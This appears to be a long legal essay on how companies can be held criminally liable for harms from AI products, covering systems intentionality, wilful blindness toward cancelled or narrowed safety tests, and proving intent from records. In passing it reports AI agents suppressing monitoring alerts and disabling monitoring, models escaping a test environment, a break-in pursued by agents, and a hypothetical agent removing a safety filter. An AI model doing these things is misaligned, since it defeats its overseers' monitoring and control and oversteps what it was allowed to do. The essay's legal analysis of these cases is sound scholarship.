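The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice that exists either throughout the company or in the part where the offence took place. Prosecutors can therefore prosecute a company whose written policies are excellent but whose staff have learned to ignore them.

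However, a company's culture is harder to prove than an email, and the company may not know in advance what kind of culture a court will consider bad. Prosecutors have seldom relied on these provisions, partly because some major federal statutes replace them with their own rules.

The story company's liability would depend on its usual practice, because a single missed report proves little about its culture. The case against it would be much stronger if the product team had launched ten earlier versions without looking at test results, earned bonuses for sign-ups and complained whenever testers asked for a delay. Prosecutors could then argue that the company had tacitly permitted its staff to release dangerous products. It would still be debatable whether tolerating ignorance of test results amounts to permitting an offence that requires knowledge.

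### Systems intentionality

Elise Bant's theory starts from the company's systems instead of its people. *Catching the corporate conscience* contrasts it with identification and other "individualistic" approaches. A court that follows Bant's theory works out what the company intended from what its policies and processes are designed to do.

Two judges of the High Court of Australia set out the theory at length in the Captain Cook College case. Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems, and that systems exist to achieve ends. She listed evidence that could reveal them, including staff scripts, pay and promotion rules, audit results and "default settings on automated programs". Justice Edelman explained that looking for a guilty individual can fail because responsibility may be spread so widely that no one person's conduct accounts for the result, and because members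 of a group may defer to a policy without intending anything by it. He compared a company to a football team, which under Australian rules can score when an opponent, rather than one of its own players, knocks the ball through the goal.

The court gave the theory only limited support. Justice Steward relied on Gordon's reasons for finding the college's conduct unconscionable, and Justice Beech-Jones agreed with a passage that includes Gordon's account of Bant's work. But he described that passage as dealing with the meaning of unconscionable conduct. He and Justice Gleeson accepted the joint judgment of Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot, who held that the regulator did not need to prove intention. The decision is therefore good authority for examining a company's systems under a statute that mentions a "system of conduct", but weaker authority for doing so elsewhere.

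Other courts may extend the theory. *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation* (2026), an entry in the University of Western Australia's research records, notes that a judge in Victoria approved it as a way to prove the mental states required for misfeasance in public office. Misfeasance concerns the deliberate or reckless abuse of public power, so a claim for it depends far more on state of mind than the college case did. Cheong argues in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* that English law has no stable way to deal with fault spread across an organisation, and sees an "implicit systems turn" in that law.

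*Rethinking Corporate Groups* (Bant, 2025) applies the theory to groups of companies, whose shared systems typically reveal the parent company's state of mind. The college's parent, Site, was liable only through Blake Wills, its chief operating officer. Bant's approach would let a court look directly at Site's part in the system, including the budget expectations that substantially drove the changes.

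The theory's weakness is that a court can mistake a badly designed system for a purposeful one. The finding depends largely on where the judge draws the system's boundaries. The story company's system could be the app alone, or the app together with its testing, bonuses and launch approvals, and each version suggests a different state of mind.

Edelman's definition of intention limits this danger. A company intends the ends it chooses and the means it chooses to reach them. If it foresees a result, even as inevitable, that is only evidence that it chose the result. In his example, a fugitive who boards a plane from London to Manchester to escape pursuit intends to go to Manchester, even if he doesn't want to be there. Edelman reasoned in the same way about the college's unsuitable enrolments.

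The story company's dangerous replies, by contrast, are a by-product of removing the filter, not a means to higher revenue. Its systems show that it intended to remove the filter, but not that it intended to give dangerous advice.

It is harder to decide whether the company's systems show knowledge. Gordon wrote that a system can imply knowledge, and gave the example of a predatory business that makes money only if it finds vulnerable customers to exploit. The story company's business does not imply knowledge in this way. Prosecutors would have a stronger argument that the company paid for tests on exactly this danger and then ran a launch process in which nobody had to read the results. That is good evidence of recklessness, but the imaginary offence requires knowledge.

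The theory fits the allegations against xAI better, because the plaintiffs say that the sexualised images were themselves a means of making money.

### How one reader changes the result

The rules differ more if someone outside the test team has read the report. The table assumes that this person understood the report and went ahead anyway.

| Rule | Head of product had read the report | Only the chief commercial officer had read it |
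|---|---|---|
| *Respondeat superior* | Guilty | Guilty |
| Collective knowledge | Guilty, without any need to add knowledge together | Guilty, without any need to add knowledge together |
| English directing mind | Not guilty | Guilty only if she had full control of the decision |
| English senior manager | Guilty if his role is significant enough | Guilty |
| Australian corporate culture | Guilty if he is a high managerial agent and the company cannot show due diligence | Almost certainly guilty, unless the company can show due diligence |
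| Systems intentionality | Depends on the system; his reading is evidence of what the launch process considered | Depends on the system, but her approval is stronger evidence |

Under most of these rules, a company is less likely to be held liable if its decision-makers do not read test reports. Collective knowledge, the culture provisions and systems intentionality all reduce that advantage, which is the best reason for having at least one of them. Collective knowledge is the crudest of the three, because it treats a company that tried and failed to share its findings the same as one that never tried. In Bank of New England, the jury had to consider the bank's efforts to inform its staff when deciding whether it had acted wilfully, and a court could consider such efforts for any offence that rests on combined knowledge.

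### When the company's own AI reads the report

Companies increasingly use AI to search documents, summarise them and check products before release. Suppose the story company has such a system with access to the shared drive. It could handle the testers' report in three ways:

- It indexes the report so that staff can ask about it, and nobody asks.
- It summarises the report in a weekly digest for the head of product.
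- It checks each new version before launch, and attaches a warning that removing the filter makes dangerous replies 40 times as common.

Under the traditional rules, none of this gives the company knowledge until a person learns of it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that the law treats AI as software or property, which cannot have a guilty mind. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law similarly treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, not an agent whose knowledge could pass to its employer.

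The digest matters because it reaches a person. Wills argued at his trial that the regulator had shown which emails he received but not which ones he read. The trial judge rejected this argument, and Edelman agreed. A court might similarly infer that the head of product read a short weekly digest addressed to him. The inference would be weaker if the AI sent him 300 warnings a day and most of them were wrong.

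A summary can also leave an executive unaware of a problem. If the AI condensed the report to "testing complete, no major issues", the chief commercial officer could honestly believe that the app was safe. The company would then have a better defence under the English rules, which depend on her state of mind. Her belief would help the company much less in an American civil case, where what the testers knew still counts.

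Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can hold people and companies responsible for what AI does without treating the AI as a person. They give an example from contract law, where American statutes recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review, and the decision to deploy the system supplies the necessary intent. This reasoning makes a company responsible for what its system does, but it is less clear that the company also knows what the system has processed.

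The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this kind of question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and one side's right to cancel depended on whether the other had known of the mistake. The court looked at what the programmer who wrote the trading software knew, because the software only followed his instructions. That approach works poorly for a language model. For example, the engineers who built the story company's AI knew nothing about a report that the testers wrote later.

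In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis argued that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is stored on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. Otherwise, he said, companies would become harder to hold liable as they moved decisions from employees to algorithms.

Diamantis drew on a theory of the human mind that the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up where it is. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. He always carries it, can consult it easily, trusts the information in it and accepted that information as true at some point.

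This idea would go too far if it were applied to companies without limits. A large company stores millions of documents, and a prosecutor who knows what went wrong can nearly always find a prediction of it among them. Companies might respond by testing less, keeping fewer records or switching off their monitoring. But Otto's notebook counts only because he relies on it, and a company could likewise be held to know only what is in the records it relies on.

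On that view, the three uses of AI lead to different results. An index that nobody consults is like a notebook left in a drawer, so the report adds nothing to what the testers already knew. The digest counts if the head of product normally relies on it to learn about test results. The launch warning is the clearest case, because the company built the check to inform this decision. It should not be able to claim it was unaware of the warning just because no employee clicked on it.

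A comparison with human testers supports this. Civil courts treat what testers learn as the company's knowledge because finding dangers is the testers' job. If the company replaced them with an AI system that ran the same tests and wrote the same report, it would count as knowing less under the traditional rules, even though it had the same information and had chosen to automate the work. A court could avoid this result by asking what task the company gave the system, much as it asks about an employee's duties. It would also have to consider the system's reliability, since a company learns very little from the warnings of a tool that is usually wrong.

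The Raine family alleges that OpenAI's classifiers flagged Adam's messages. Under the traditional rules, OpenAI did not know about the messages if no employee saw the flags. On Diamantis's view, it might have known, because the classifiers existed to detect such messages. The answer would depend on how accurate the classifiers were and what OpenAI used them for.

The gap in the traditional rules is widest if the AI can also act. Suppose the story company lets an AI agent adjust its settings to increase sign-ups, and the agent reads the test report and removes the filter. No employee knows the result or makes the decision, so there is no guilty person whose offence *respondeat superior* or section 250 could attribute to the company. Edelman's reasoning could still apply to the company. He wrote that the actions of "automated processes" can count as the corporation's own if they arise from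 a system built with the authority of the people who control it. But he was describing actions and intentions, and no judge in the case had to decide what an automated process knows.

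## Wilful blindness applied to AI testing and monitoring

The story company's testers wrote a report, even if nobody outside their team read it. A company can also make sure that no report exists. Suppose instead that in March a tester tries the app with its output filter off and gets several answers about painkillers that look dangerous to him, though he is not a pharmacist. He tells the chief commercial officer, who thinks he is very probably right. A pharmacist is due to grade the answers to a full set of questions on Thursday, but the officer cancels the test and approves the version without the filter.

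If nobody confirmed that a product gives dangerous medical advice, a defendant charged with a hypothetical offence of knowingly supplying such a product can truthfully say so. Courts developed the doctrine of wilful blindness for defendants who deliberately keep themselves ignorant.

### How the doctrine developed

In the leading American case, from the 1970s, a stranger in a Tijuana bar offered a man named Jewell $100 to drive a car north across the border. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. Jewell testified that he did not know about the marijuana, but the jury could have concluded that he knew of the compartment, had good reason to suspect what it held and avoided making sure. The trial judge told jurors they could convict him if his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth.

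In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), nine of 13 Ninth Circuit appeal judges upheld the conviction. They reasoned that people who keep themselves ignorant are as blameworthy as people who know, and that in ordinary speech we "know" many things without being certain of them. They also warned that the opposite rule would make deliberate ignorance a defence, which drug traffickers would exploit.

The majority relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, under which a person knows a fact if they are "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless they actually believe that it does not exist. Judge Anthony Kennedy dissented, partly because the trial judge had not told the jury about either condition. He wrote that a child who carries a gift-wrapped package home from Mexico and deliberately does not look inside is innocent unless the child knows that it very probably contains drugs.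 The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, includes both conditions and rules out convicting someone who was merely "negligent, careless, or foolish".

However, section 2.02(7) differs from wilful blindness because it does not require the defendant to have avoided learning the truth, as Simons (2022) points out in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*. The chief commercial officer might therefore meet the section's test for knowledge once she accepted that the tester was very probably right, whether or not she cancelled the testing.

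The US Supreme Court set out a two-part test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It chose a fryer sold outside the United States, which carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him it was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a favourable opinion.

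Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that its customers' sales infringed a patent. The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness counts as such knowledge if:

1. the defendant believed there was a high probability that the fact existed; and
2. the defendant took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The court found enough evidence of both. The justices could think of no reason for Pentalpha's chief executive not to tell his lawyer about the copying, except to be able to deny knowledge later. Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, was the only dissenter.

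Both parts distinguish wilful blindness from recklessness and negligence. If the chief commercial officer had thought there was a one-in-five chance that the tester was right and launched without waiting for Thursday, she would have been reckless but not wilfully blind. Simons describes wilful blindness as recklessness plus a culpable motive for not finding out.

Courts rarely define "high probability", though Simons is nearly certain that the drafters of the Model Penal Code meant more than 50 percent. Courts also disagree about whether failing to ask questions is enough. The Supreme Court required "active efforts" to avoid knowledge. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, has accepted a purely mental effort to suppress one's curiosity, but it added that defendants need not be as inquisitive as the children's book character Curious George. The English scholar Glanville Williams, whom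 the Jewell majority quoted, thought it enough for someone with suspicions to make no further enquiries in order to stay ignorant.

According to Simons, courts have used wilful blindness to establish that a defendant knew an existing fact, but not that a future result would follow. Prosecutors could use it to show that the chief commercial officer knew the app was giving dangerous advice. In a homicide case, they would have to rely on recklessness or negligence, because the doctrine would not establish that she knew someone would die.

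### Cancelled tests, missing logs and unread warnings

The table applies the two-part test to decisions the story company might make. In every case the app really does give dangerous advice.

| Decision | Believed the danger highly probable? | Acted to avoid confirming it? | Wilfully blind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief commercial officer cancels Thursday's test so that there will be no results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
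| She postpones it for a week because the pharmacist is ill, and launches anyway | Yes | No | No, but probably reckless |
| She has logging turned off so that dangerous replies leave no trace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company never logs conversations, to protect users' privacy | No | No | No |
| She tells the testers to drop every question about doses, expecting those to fail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff leave an outside researcher's warning unopened | Perhaps | Disputed | Usually not |
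| Nobody ever thought of testing medical advice | No | No | No, but perhaps negligent |

Cancelling a test is the clearest case of wilful blindness when the person who cancels it wants to avoid the result. Most companies will also have a commercial reason to offer. Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, imagines the chief executive of a car company who suspects that managers are doctoring emissions tests. He refuses an internal investigation because he would rather spend the money on a new headquarters. That refusal might be just a bad decision. But he also orders his advisers never to mention the subject again and to avoid engineers who might know about it, which saving money does not explain.

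Most courts require that the defendant aimed to stay ignorant. Sarch prefers a wider rule that also covers people who know their decision will leave them ignorant, whatever its aim. The choice between these rules would matter in a case of rushed testing. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI shortened its tests of GPT-4o to launch before a Google event. Even if that is true, launching before a rival is a different aim from staying ignorant. The family would also have to show that someone believed a particular danger was highly probable.

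Turning off logging is an active step, so the dispute is likely to be about what the company believed and why it turned logging off. Logs of private conversations are a risk to users, so a company that never kept them has a good explanation. That explanation is much weaker if the company stopped logging the week after staff noticed dangerous replies. It is weaker still if the company kept the conversations and turned off only the labels that marked replies as dangerous, because removing the labels doesn't protect users' privacy. Deleting old logs is different, because staff who have read them already know what they contained.

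The same analysis applies to OpenAI's July 2026 test, which ran without monitoring of the models' written reasoning. Leaving out a monitor is wilful blindness only if someone believed that the models were very probably escaping their test environment and left it out to avoid seeing this. OpenAI's published account shows that there were warnings, but not that anyone left out the monitoring for this reason.

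**Narrowing a test** closely resembles what Pentalpha did. Its lawyer gave an honest opinion about the facts he had, and the story company's testers could honestly report that the app passed every question they asked. A narrowed test is more useful to a dishonest company than no test, because it produces a document suggesting that the app is safe. But every test leaves something out, so a prosecutor would need evidence that whoever removed the questions expected the app to fail them, such as earlier failures on the same questions.

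Other executives may sincerely rely on the result. A head of product who reads "passed" without knowing about the missing questions actually believes that the app is safe and is not wilfully blind. Under the Model Penal Code, that belief is a defence even if a more careful reader would have asked what the test covered.

**Ignoring an outside report** has different legal consequences depending on what employees knew or suspected. If they read the researcher's transcripts and recognise the danger, they have actual knowledge, and prosecutors do not need the doctrine of wilful blindness. If the message sits unread among thousands of complaints, the company may just be badly organised. The case is harder if an employee sees the subject line "your app recommended a fatal dose", guesses that it is true and does not open the message. The Supreme Court's phrase "active efforts" suggests that this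 is not enough for wilful blindness, while Williams's version of the doctrine would probably cover it. A manager who sets up a rule sending all such messages to a mailbox nobody reads has taken an active step on either view.

**Never having built a test** usually meets neither part, because someone who has not thought of a danger cannot believe it is highly probable. The answer changes if an engineer proposes a test and explains why the app will probably fail it, and a manager refuses so that the company will not learn the result. That manager has done much the same as one who cancels a scheduled test.

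In *Beyond Willful Ignorance* (2017), Sarch went further, proposing that repeatedly and recklessly remaining ignorant should sometimes count as knowledge too. He was concerned with lawyers and accountants who have reasons not to look closely at their clients' fraud. His proposal could also apply to a developer that released ten models in a row, suspecting each time that it should have checked for a danger but never checking. But he was proposing a change to the law, and courts applying the Global-Tech test would not treat that developer's ignorance as knowledge unless it had deliberately avoided finding out.

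### Whether avoiding the truth is as bad as knowing it

The doctrine of wilful blindness lets a court punish people as if they knew a fact that they deliberately avoided learning. The usual justification is that they are as culpable as people who did know. To test this, Sarch compares two people who commit the same act in the same circumstances, except that one knows the crucial fact and the other is wilfully ignorant of it. If the wilfully ignorant person is always at least as blameworthy as the one who knows, courts are right to treat them alike.

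Sarch thinks this is true only sometimes. On his theory, people are culpable to the extent that their actions show too little regard for other people's legally protected interests. A wilfully ignorant person has already shown some disregard by taking the risk, as any reckless person does. In *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine*, Sarch identifies a second wrong that could raise that person's fault to the level of knowledge, which is breaching a duty to investigate reasonably. Ferzan's review of Sarch's book, titled *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant*, summarises the position as two culpabilities that together equal knowledge.

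The second wrong can be slight. Simons recounts Sarch's example of a drug maker that does not investigate whether its drug harms a few patients, because the delay would keep a valuable treatment from many others. Even if the company should have investigated, its decision was nearly justified, and it is less culpable than a company that sells the drug knowing it will severely harm those patients. A hospital poisons unit that skips a two-month study because its doctors urgently need an unfiltered model could be in the same position. The chief commercial officer was not in that position, because a pharmacist was coming on Thursday and she would have had to wait only two or three days.

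Critics object to treating wilful ignorance as equivalent to knowledge. The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan regard the typical wilfully ignorant person as reckless. Douglas Husak and Craig Callender think wilfully ignorant people are sometimes less culpable than those who know and sometimes more. According to Simons, Husak and Callender would require people who have suspicions to take reasonable steps to learn the facts, but would punish those who fail to do so less severely than those who know.

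Gideon Yaffe, by contrast, defends equal culpability in some cases. He uses an expected utility model, which weighs possible outcomes by their probability, to argue that failing to inquire can show as much disregard for others as knowingly committing the crime. In *Ignorance Lost* (2018), Sarch replied that Yaffe's proof fails in some realistic cases and makes culpability depend on motive in a way that fits poorly with criminal law.

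In *Global-Tech*, Kennedy doubted that a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying is as bad as one who knowingly presents false testimony. Even if they were equally bad, he thought a legislature should decide whether to punish them alike, rather than judges stretching the word "knowledge" to do so. This is a serious objection to judges extending criminal statutes, but a legislature could still write wilful blindness into a new AI law.

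Simons has also suggested asking whether the defendant would have gone ahead even with full knowledge. If the chief commercial officer would have launched the app after seeing a bad result, her ignorance made no difference to her choice and arguably shouldn't reduce her punishment. If she would have restored the filter, she differs from someone who launches knowing the result. The answer matters for blame, but courts would have to guess it, and the best evidence would be how she responded to earlier bad results.

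Even a sound theory of wilful blindness may not work in court. Simons reviewed hundreds of recent cases and found that judges often failed to explain how wilful blindness differs from recklessness, and that appeal courts almost never reversed convictions because of faulty instructions. In experiments, people asked to apply the Model Penal Code's categories could not reliably tell knowledge from recklessness. Simons therefore wants courts to suspend the doctrine, or at least restrict it to people with a highly culpable reason for not investigating, until research shows that jurors can apply it fairly.

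Companies also pose a problem because one employee can keep another ignorant. Suppose the tester's manager tells him to stop talking to the chief commercial officer, so she never hears about the painkillers. She is not wilfully blind, and the manager may not have approved the launch. Sarch argues that when employees culpably keep others in a company ignorant, courts can sometimes treat the company as having the missing knowledge. This is narrower than adding together everything employees know, because it requires someone to have wrongly blocked information.

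### Perrier's score for what a company could find out

AI can greatly reduce the effort of finding things out, which weakens the excuse that checking would have taken too long. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to measure this. He builds on the theory behind Otto's notebook and scores each procedure, or "pipeline", that a company could use to establish a fact.

A pipeline can go wrong in three ways. It can miss the relevant evidence (retrieval error), state the evidence wrongly when it writes an answer (generation error), or misjudge whether the evidence proves the point (verification error). If these errors are independent, the pipeline succeeds only when all three steps do:

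*Total error = 1 − (1 − retrieval error) × (1 − generation error) × (1 − verification error)*

Perrier then discounts the pipeline for its cost, usually measured in time. The discount depends on a reference time, which represents how long a search may reasonably take in that setting:

*Cost discount = 1 ÷ (1 + time taken ÷ reference time)*

An instant check has a discount factor of 1, and one that takes exactly the reference time has a factor of 0.5. The pipeline's score combines speed and reliability:

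*Score = cost discount × (1 − total error)*

The company's overall score for a fact is the score of its best available pipeline. If that score reaches a chosen threshold, the company counts as knowing the fact under the model.

Suppose the story company has an automated test that takes ten minutes, and the reference time is 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes. The test's retrieval and verification errors are 5 percent each. Its generation error is zero because it writes no summary. The total error is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.0975. The cost discount is 1 ÷ (1 + 10/1,440), or about 0.993. The score is the discount multiplied by one minus the total error, which is 0.993 × 0.9025, or about 0.90. This is well above the threshold of 0.7 that Perrier uses in his simulations.

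Under the model, a company has actual knowledge if it ran a good enough pipeline, and constructive knowledge if it had one available but did not run it. The company is reckless if it relies on a pipeline despite clear evidence that the pipeline is unreliable, and negligent if it fails to maintain adequate systems for finding out about important risks.

Perrier's definition of wilful blindness builds on the legal one, which requires a company to be aware that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Perrier's model also requires a test, with a score close to 1, that would have settled the matter with trivial effort. Courts would then look for evidence that the company chose not to run the test or arranged its systems to prevent it from running. For example, a company might disable a search index known to hold incriminating data or filter out alerts from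 a reliable compliance system. In another example, a scientist notices signs of a serious side effect in a drug trial and could confirm it with a simple calculation, but her manager tells her not to go "chasing statistical ghosts".

The formula is useful against a company that says it could not have checked. If a ten-minute test would have revealed the danger with about 90 percent reliability, the company needs another explanation for not running it. But the result depends heavily on numbers that somebody has to choose. For the same test and the same danger, changing the reference time from 24 hours to one hour gives a score of 0.77. Changing it to ten minutes gives 0.45, and the company no longer counts as "knowing" about the danger.

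In Perrier's own simulation, an older company's search finds all the right documents in 5.9 seconds without error, yet scores 0.63, which is below the threshold. That score implies a reference time of about ten seconds. Few judges would accept that a company lacked access to a fact because finding it took six seconds.

Perrier suggests that regulatory guidance could supply thresholds and leaves it to future research to justify them. Until someone does that, each side in a lawsuit can propose the figures that suit it. A company can also influence its score by how carefully it measures its own errors. Perrier sensibly uses a cautious upper estimate of each error rate, and this estimate falls as the company checks more cases. If the story company had measured its two 5 percent error rates on only 100 cases each, his formula at 95 percent confidence would raise both to about 17 percent, and the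 score would fall to 0.68, just under the threshold. Perrier would treat a failure to validate an important system as evidence of recklessness, but the company would still have avoided a finding of knowledge by checking fewer cases.

The score also measures the quality of a test rather than its results. Perrier blurs this distinction in an example about a medical device, where a reliable monitoring system detects too many failures. He says the resulting low score shows that the device is unsafe, but his formula gives a fast and accurate test a high score whatever the results.

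The main difficulty is that an easy test shows that a company could have checked, but not why it didn't. Perrier's formula leaves out what the chief commercial officer believed and why she cancelled the test, so her score would be the same if she had never heard of the tester's painkiller answers. His written definition requires belief and deliberate avoidance, but he is less strict when discussing his simulation. There he suggests that a regulator could treat reliance on a crude keyword search as a deliberate choice to avoid knowledge, although many companies use poor search tools because nobody has replaced them. A court could use Perrier's score to decide whether checking was easy, but it would still need testimony and documents to decide why nobody checked.

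### The incentive not to test

In Perrier's simulation, the company with better tools is treated as knowing more. This points to the main objection to basing liability on knowledge, which is that it can reward companies for not testing. If the story company runs no test and someone is poisoned, it may be negligent. But if it runs a thorough test, finds a danger and launches anyway, the same injury could bring punitive damages or a criminal charge, so a cautious lawyer might advise against running the test.

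The objection matters mainly because AI companies can seldom fix everything they find. A company that removes a danger has nothing to fear from having known about it. But in the earlier version of the example, the story company's app gave five dangerous replies to 10,000 questions even with its filter on. Any developer that tests a language model thoroughly will have a record of harmful replies that it could not entirely prevent, and a plaintiff can present that record as proof that the developer knew of the danger.

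Wilful blindness is meant to remove the advantage of ignorance. Sarch observes that if ignorance always prevented conviction, people would have a clear incentive to remain ignorant while committing crimes. But the doctrine applies only once someone has a strong suspicion. A company that wants to avoid liability can choose not to hire testers before anyone has tried its app or raised a concern. The doctrine therefore applies more reliably to a company that cancels a scheduled test because it suspects a problem than to one that never hires testers.

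Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues the opposite, that liability gives companies a direct financial reason to identify risks, test for them and build protections before release. Both views can be right because they concern different kinds of liability. A company saves money by finding dangers early if it must pay for the harm it causes regardless of what it knew, but it may save money by not looking if it pays only when it knew of the danger.

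Legislatures can weaken the incentive to avoid knowing about risks by making compensation depend less on what a company knew. Under strict liability, compensation does not depend on knowledge at all. Negligence reduces the dependence only in part, because a company can be careless in failing to run a test that competent companies run. LawAI expects courts in negligence cases to focus fairly narrowly on whether an AI company used well-established safety practices. That would encourage companies to run standard tests but give them little reason to invent tests for unfamiliar dangers. Strict liability would also cover harm from those dangers.

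Knowledge would still matter for punishment, and the law could punish a defendant for avoiding that knowledge. Minnesota's law on environmental crimes comes close to this. As Simons notes, prosecutors there may establish knowledge with evidence that a person took "affirmative steps to shield the person from relevant information". A legislature could go further and make it a separate offence to cancel or distort a safety test to avoid its result. Courts would not have to pretend that the defendant knew the truth, and the penalty could be lower than for knowing misconduct, as Husak and Callender recommend. Prosecutors would still have to prove why the defendant acted, and the offence would not cover a company that never considered testing.

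Another reply is to protect findings made in good faith. Under an audit policy revised in 2000, the US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a civil penalty for a company that discovers a violation through its own systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60. The agency can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rules. An AI law could similarly stop plaintiffs from using a test result to seek punitive damages if the company reported the result and acted on it promptly.

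The protection should depend on how the company responds to its test results. If the protection covered every result, the story company could test the app, learn that it was dangerous, leave the filter off and keep the evidence out of court. Deciding what counts as acting on a result would be harder for a language model than for a leaking pipe, because the developer may reduce dangerous replies without eliminating them. A regulator could require a specified reduction in dangerous replies, or a written explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable.

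**Mandatory testing** takes away a company's option to stay ignorant of a danger by not testing for it. If the law requires a test of a model's medical advice before launch, a company that skips it has broken the law, and nobody has to prove what its executives suspected. Of these measures, only mandatory testing directly covers a company that has never thought about a danger, provided regulators have thought of it. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them.

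A required test can still be narrow. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes leading AI developers' testing procedures as highly opaque, and says that checking their systems is left largely to the companies themselves or to evaluators they hire. A developer that chooses what to test could comply with a testing law and learn very little, much as Pentalpha obtained a legal opinion by leaving out the fact that mattered. A testing law would work better if someone other than the developer chose at least some of the tests, and if evaluators could use incident logs and earlier failures to decide where to look.

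## Proving intent from records and conduct

People who cancel a safety test to avoid its result, or remove a filter to attract customers who want harmful material, seldom write down that reason. Courts have to infer it from what the company knew, what it did and what else it could have done.

The US Supreme Court inferred intent from records and conduct in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files from one another's computers, and film studios and record companies sued them over their users' piracy. The two software companies ran no central server, so they did not know who was copying which file. According to the opinion, the studios' statistician found that nearly 90 percent of the files available on Grokster's network were copyrighted. Grokster and StreamCast disputed that figure but admitted that most downloads were unlawful.

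The court held that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". It found strong evidence of that object in the companies' efforts to attract former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that was losing in court. In one draft advertisement, StreamCast raised the possibility that judges would close Napster and asked, "What will you do to get around it?" Neither company had tried to build a filter, and both sold advertising, so they earned more when people copied more.

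The justices wrote that the revenue model alone would not justify inferring an unlawful purpose, and neither would the missing filter alone if the software had substantial lawful uses. The court counted both because they fitted the evidence of which users the companies were courting. Whether StreamCast had ever published the advertisement did not matter, since a draft is also evidence of what a company wants. The court then sent the case back to the lower courts, which had wrongly ruled for the companies without a trial.

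### What different records can show

Version histories are the best evidence of when a rule changed. Software teams usually keep prompts and written policies in a system that stores every edit with the author, the date and a short explanation. A lawyer can find the day an instruction disappeared and check what else happened that week. But a public history, such as the one for OpenAI's rulebook, does not show when new wording reached the model.

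Configuration logs are closer to what users experienced because they record the settings that were running. The size of a change can matter as much as its timing. Complaints that a filter blocks questions about vitamins would explain a company's decision to stop filtering those questions, but only part of a decision to stop filtering questions about every drug.

Investigators also have to establish who made the change. Boone reports that, according to California's lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A log entry showing that monitoring stopped is not evidence of a manager's purpose if an agent stopped it without instructions.

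Harm rates from before and after a change show its effect, but they are evidence of what the company expected only if someone saw comparable figures before deciding, as managers at Captain Cook College did with the Sero audit. Later figures can still count against the company. If it watches harmful replies rise and leaves the setting alone for three months, it has accepted those replies, even if the rise surprised it at first.

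A launch approval identifies who made the decision and which documents they had. A staff objection can prove that the decision-maker was warned, provided it was specific and reached them. "The app gave unsafe insulin doses in 14 of 50 tests" is much stronger evidence of a warning than "I'm uneasy about this release." The response may be more useful than the objection, because a manager who answers with reasons, or delays part of the launch, has at least considered the risk.

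Revenue targets are weak evidence of intent unless the revenue depends on the harm, because nearly every company plans to grow. A forecast that half the new subscribers will come for material the filter blocks is stronger evidence, because the company's plan then depends on that material. Marketing is usually stronger still, since a company that advertises a use can hardly deny wanting customers for it.

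The fact that rivals had a safeguard is better evidence of carelessness than of purpose. A company can argue that no rival had the safeguard either, but this is only a partial defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for lacking radios that would have picked up storm warnings, although few tugs carried them.

A company's response to reports of harm can be especially revealing, because the company can no longer claim ignorance. StreamCast turned down another firm's offer to help monitor piracy, and blocked the internet addresses of people it suspected of monitoring its network. A company that merely lacked the money for a filter would have had little reason to block those addresses.

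Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts also examine the AI system itself. They would treat its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the care its makers took. Judging care by the safety architecture is sensible, and an expert can often study a system's safeguards without reading anyone's email. Inferring intent from the system's pursuit of goals is riskier. OpenAI's agents pursued the break-in at Hugging Face with great persistence, but that is poor evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted it.

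### When a user commits the wrong

A company's purpose matters most when someone else uses its product to commit a wrong. American courts are reluctant to hold a supplier responsible just because it knew some customers would misuse what it sold. Just Security compares two prosecutions that ended very differently.

In 2018 federal authorities seized Backpage.com, a classified advertising website they described as the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads. Prosecutors alleged that its staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from ads and then posted the edited ads. They also alleged that staff coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators, and that the company capped the number of child-exploitation alerts it sent to the national clearinghouse for missing children. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty. In 2023 a jury convicted three other executives,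 though it convicted one of them, the co-founder Michael Lacey, on only one count, for money laundering.

In 2014 prosecutors charged FedEx over parcels it carried for online pharmacies, which sold controlled drugs to people who had only filled in a questionnaire. The government alleged that drug regulators and Congress had repeatedly warned FedEx, and that it kept shipping for some pharmacies after police had arrested their owners. Four days into the trial, prosecutors dropped the case without saying why. The judge had asked to hear from two federal drug agents who were in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop. UPS had already paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.

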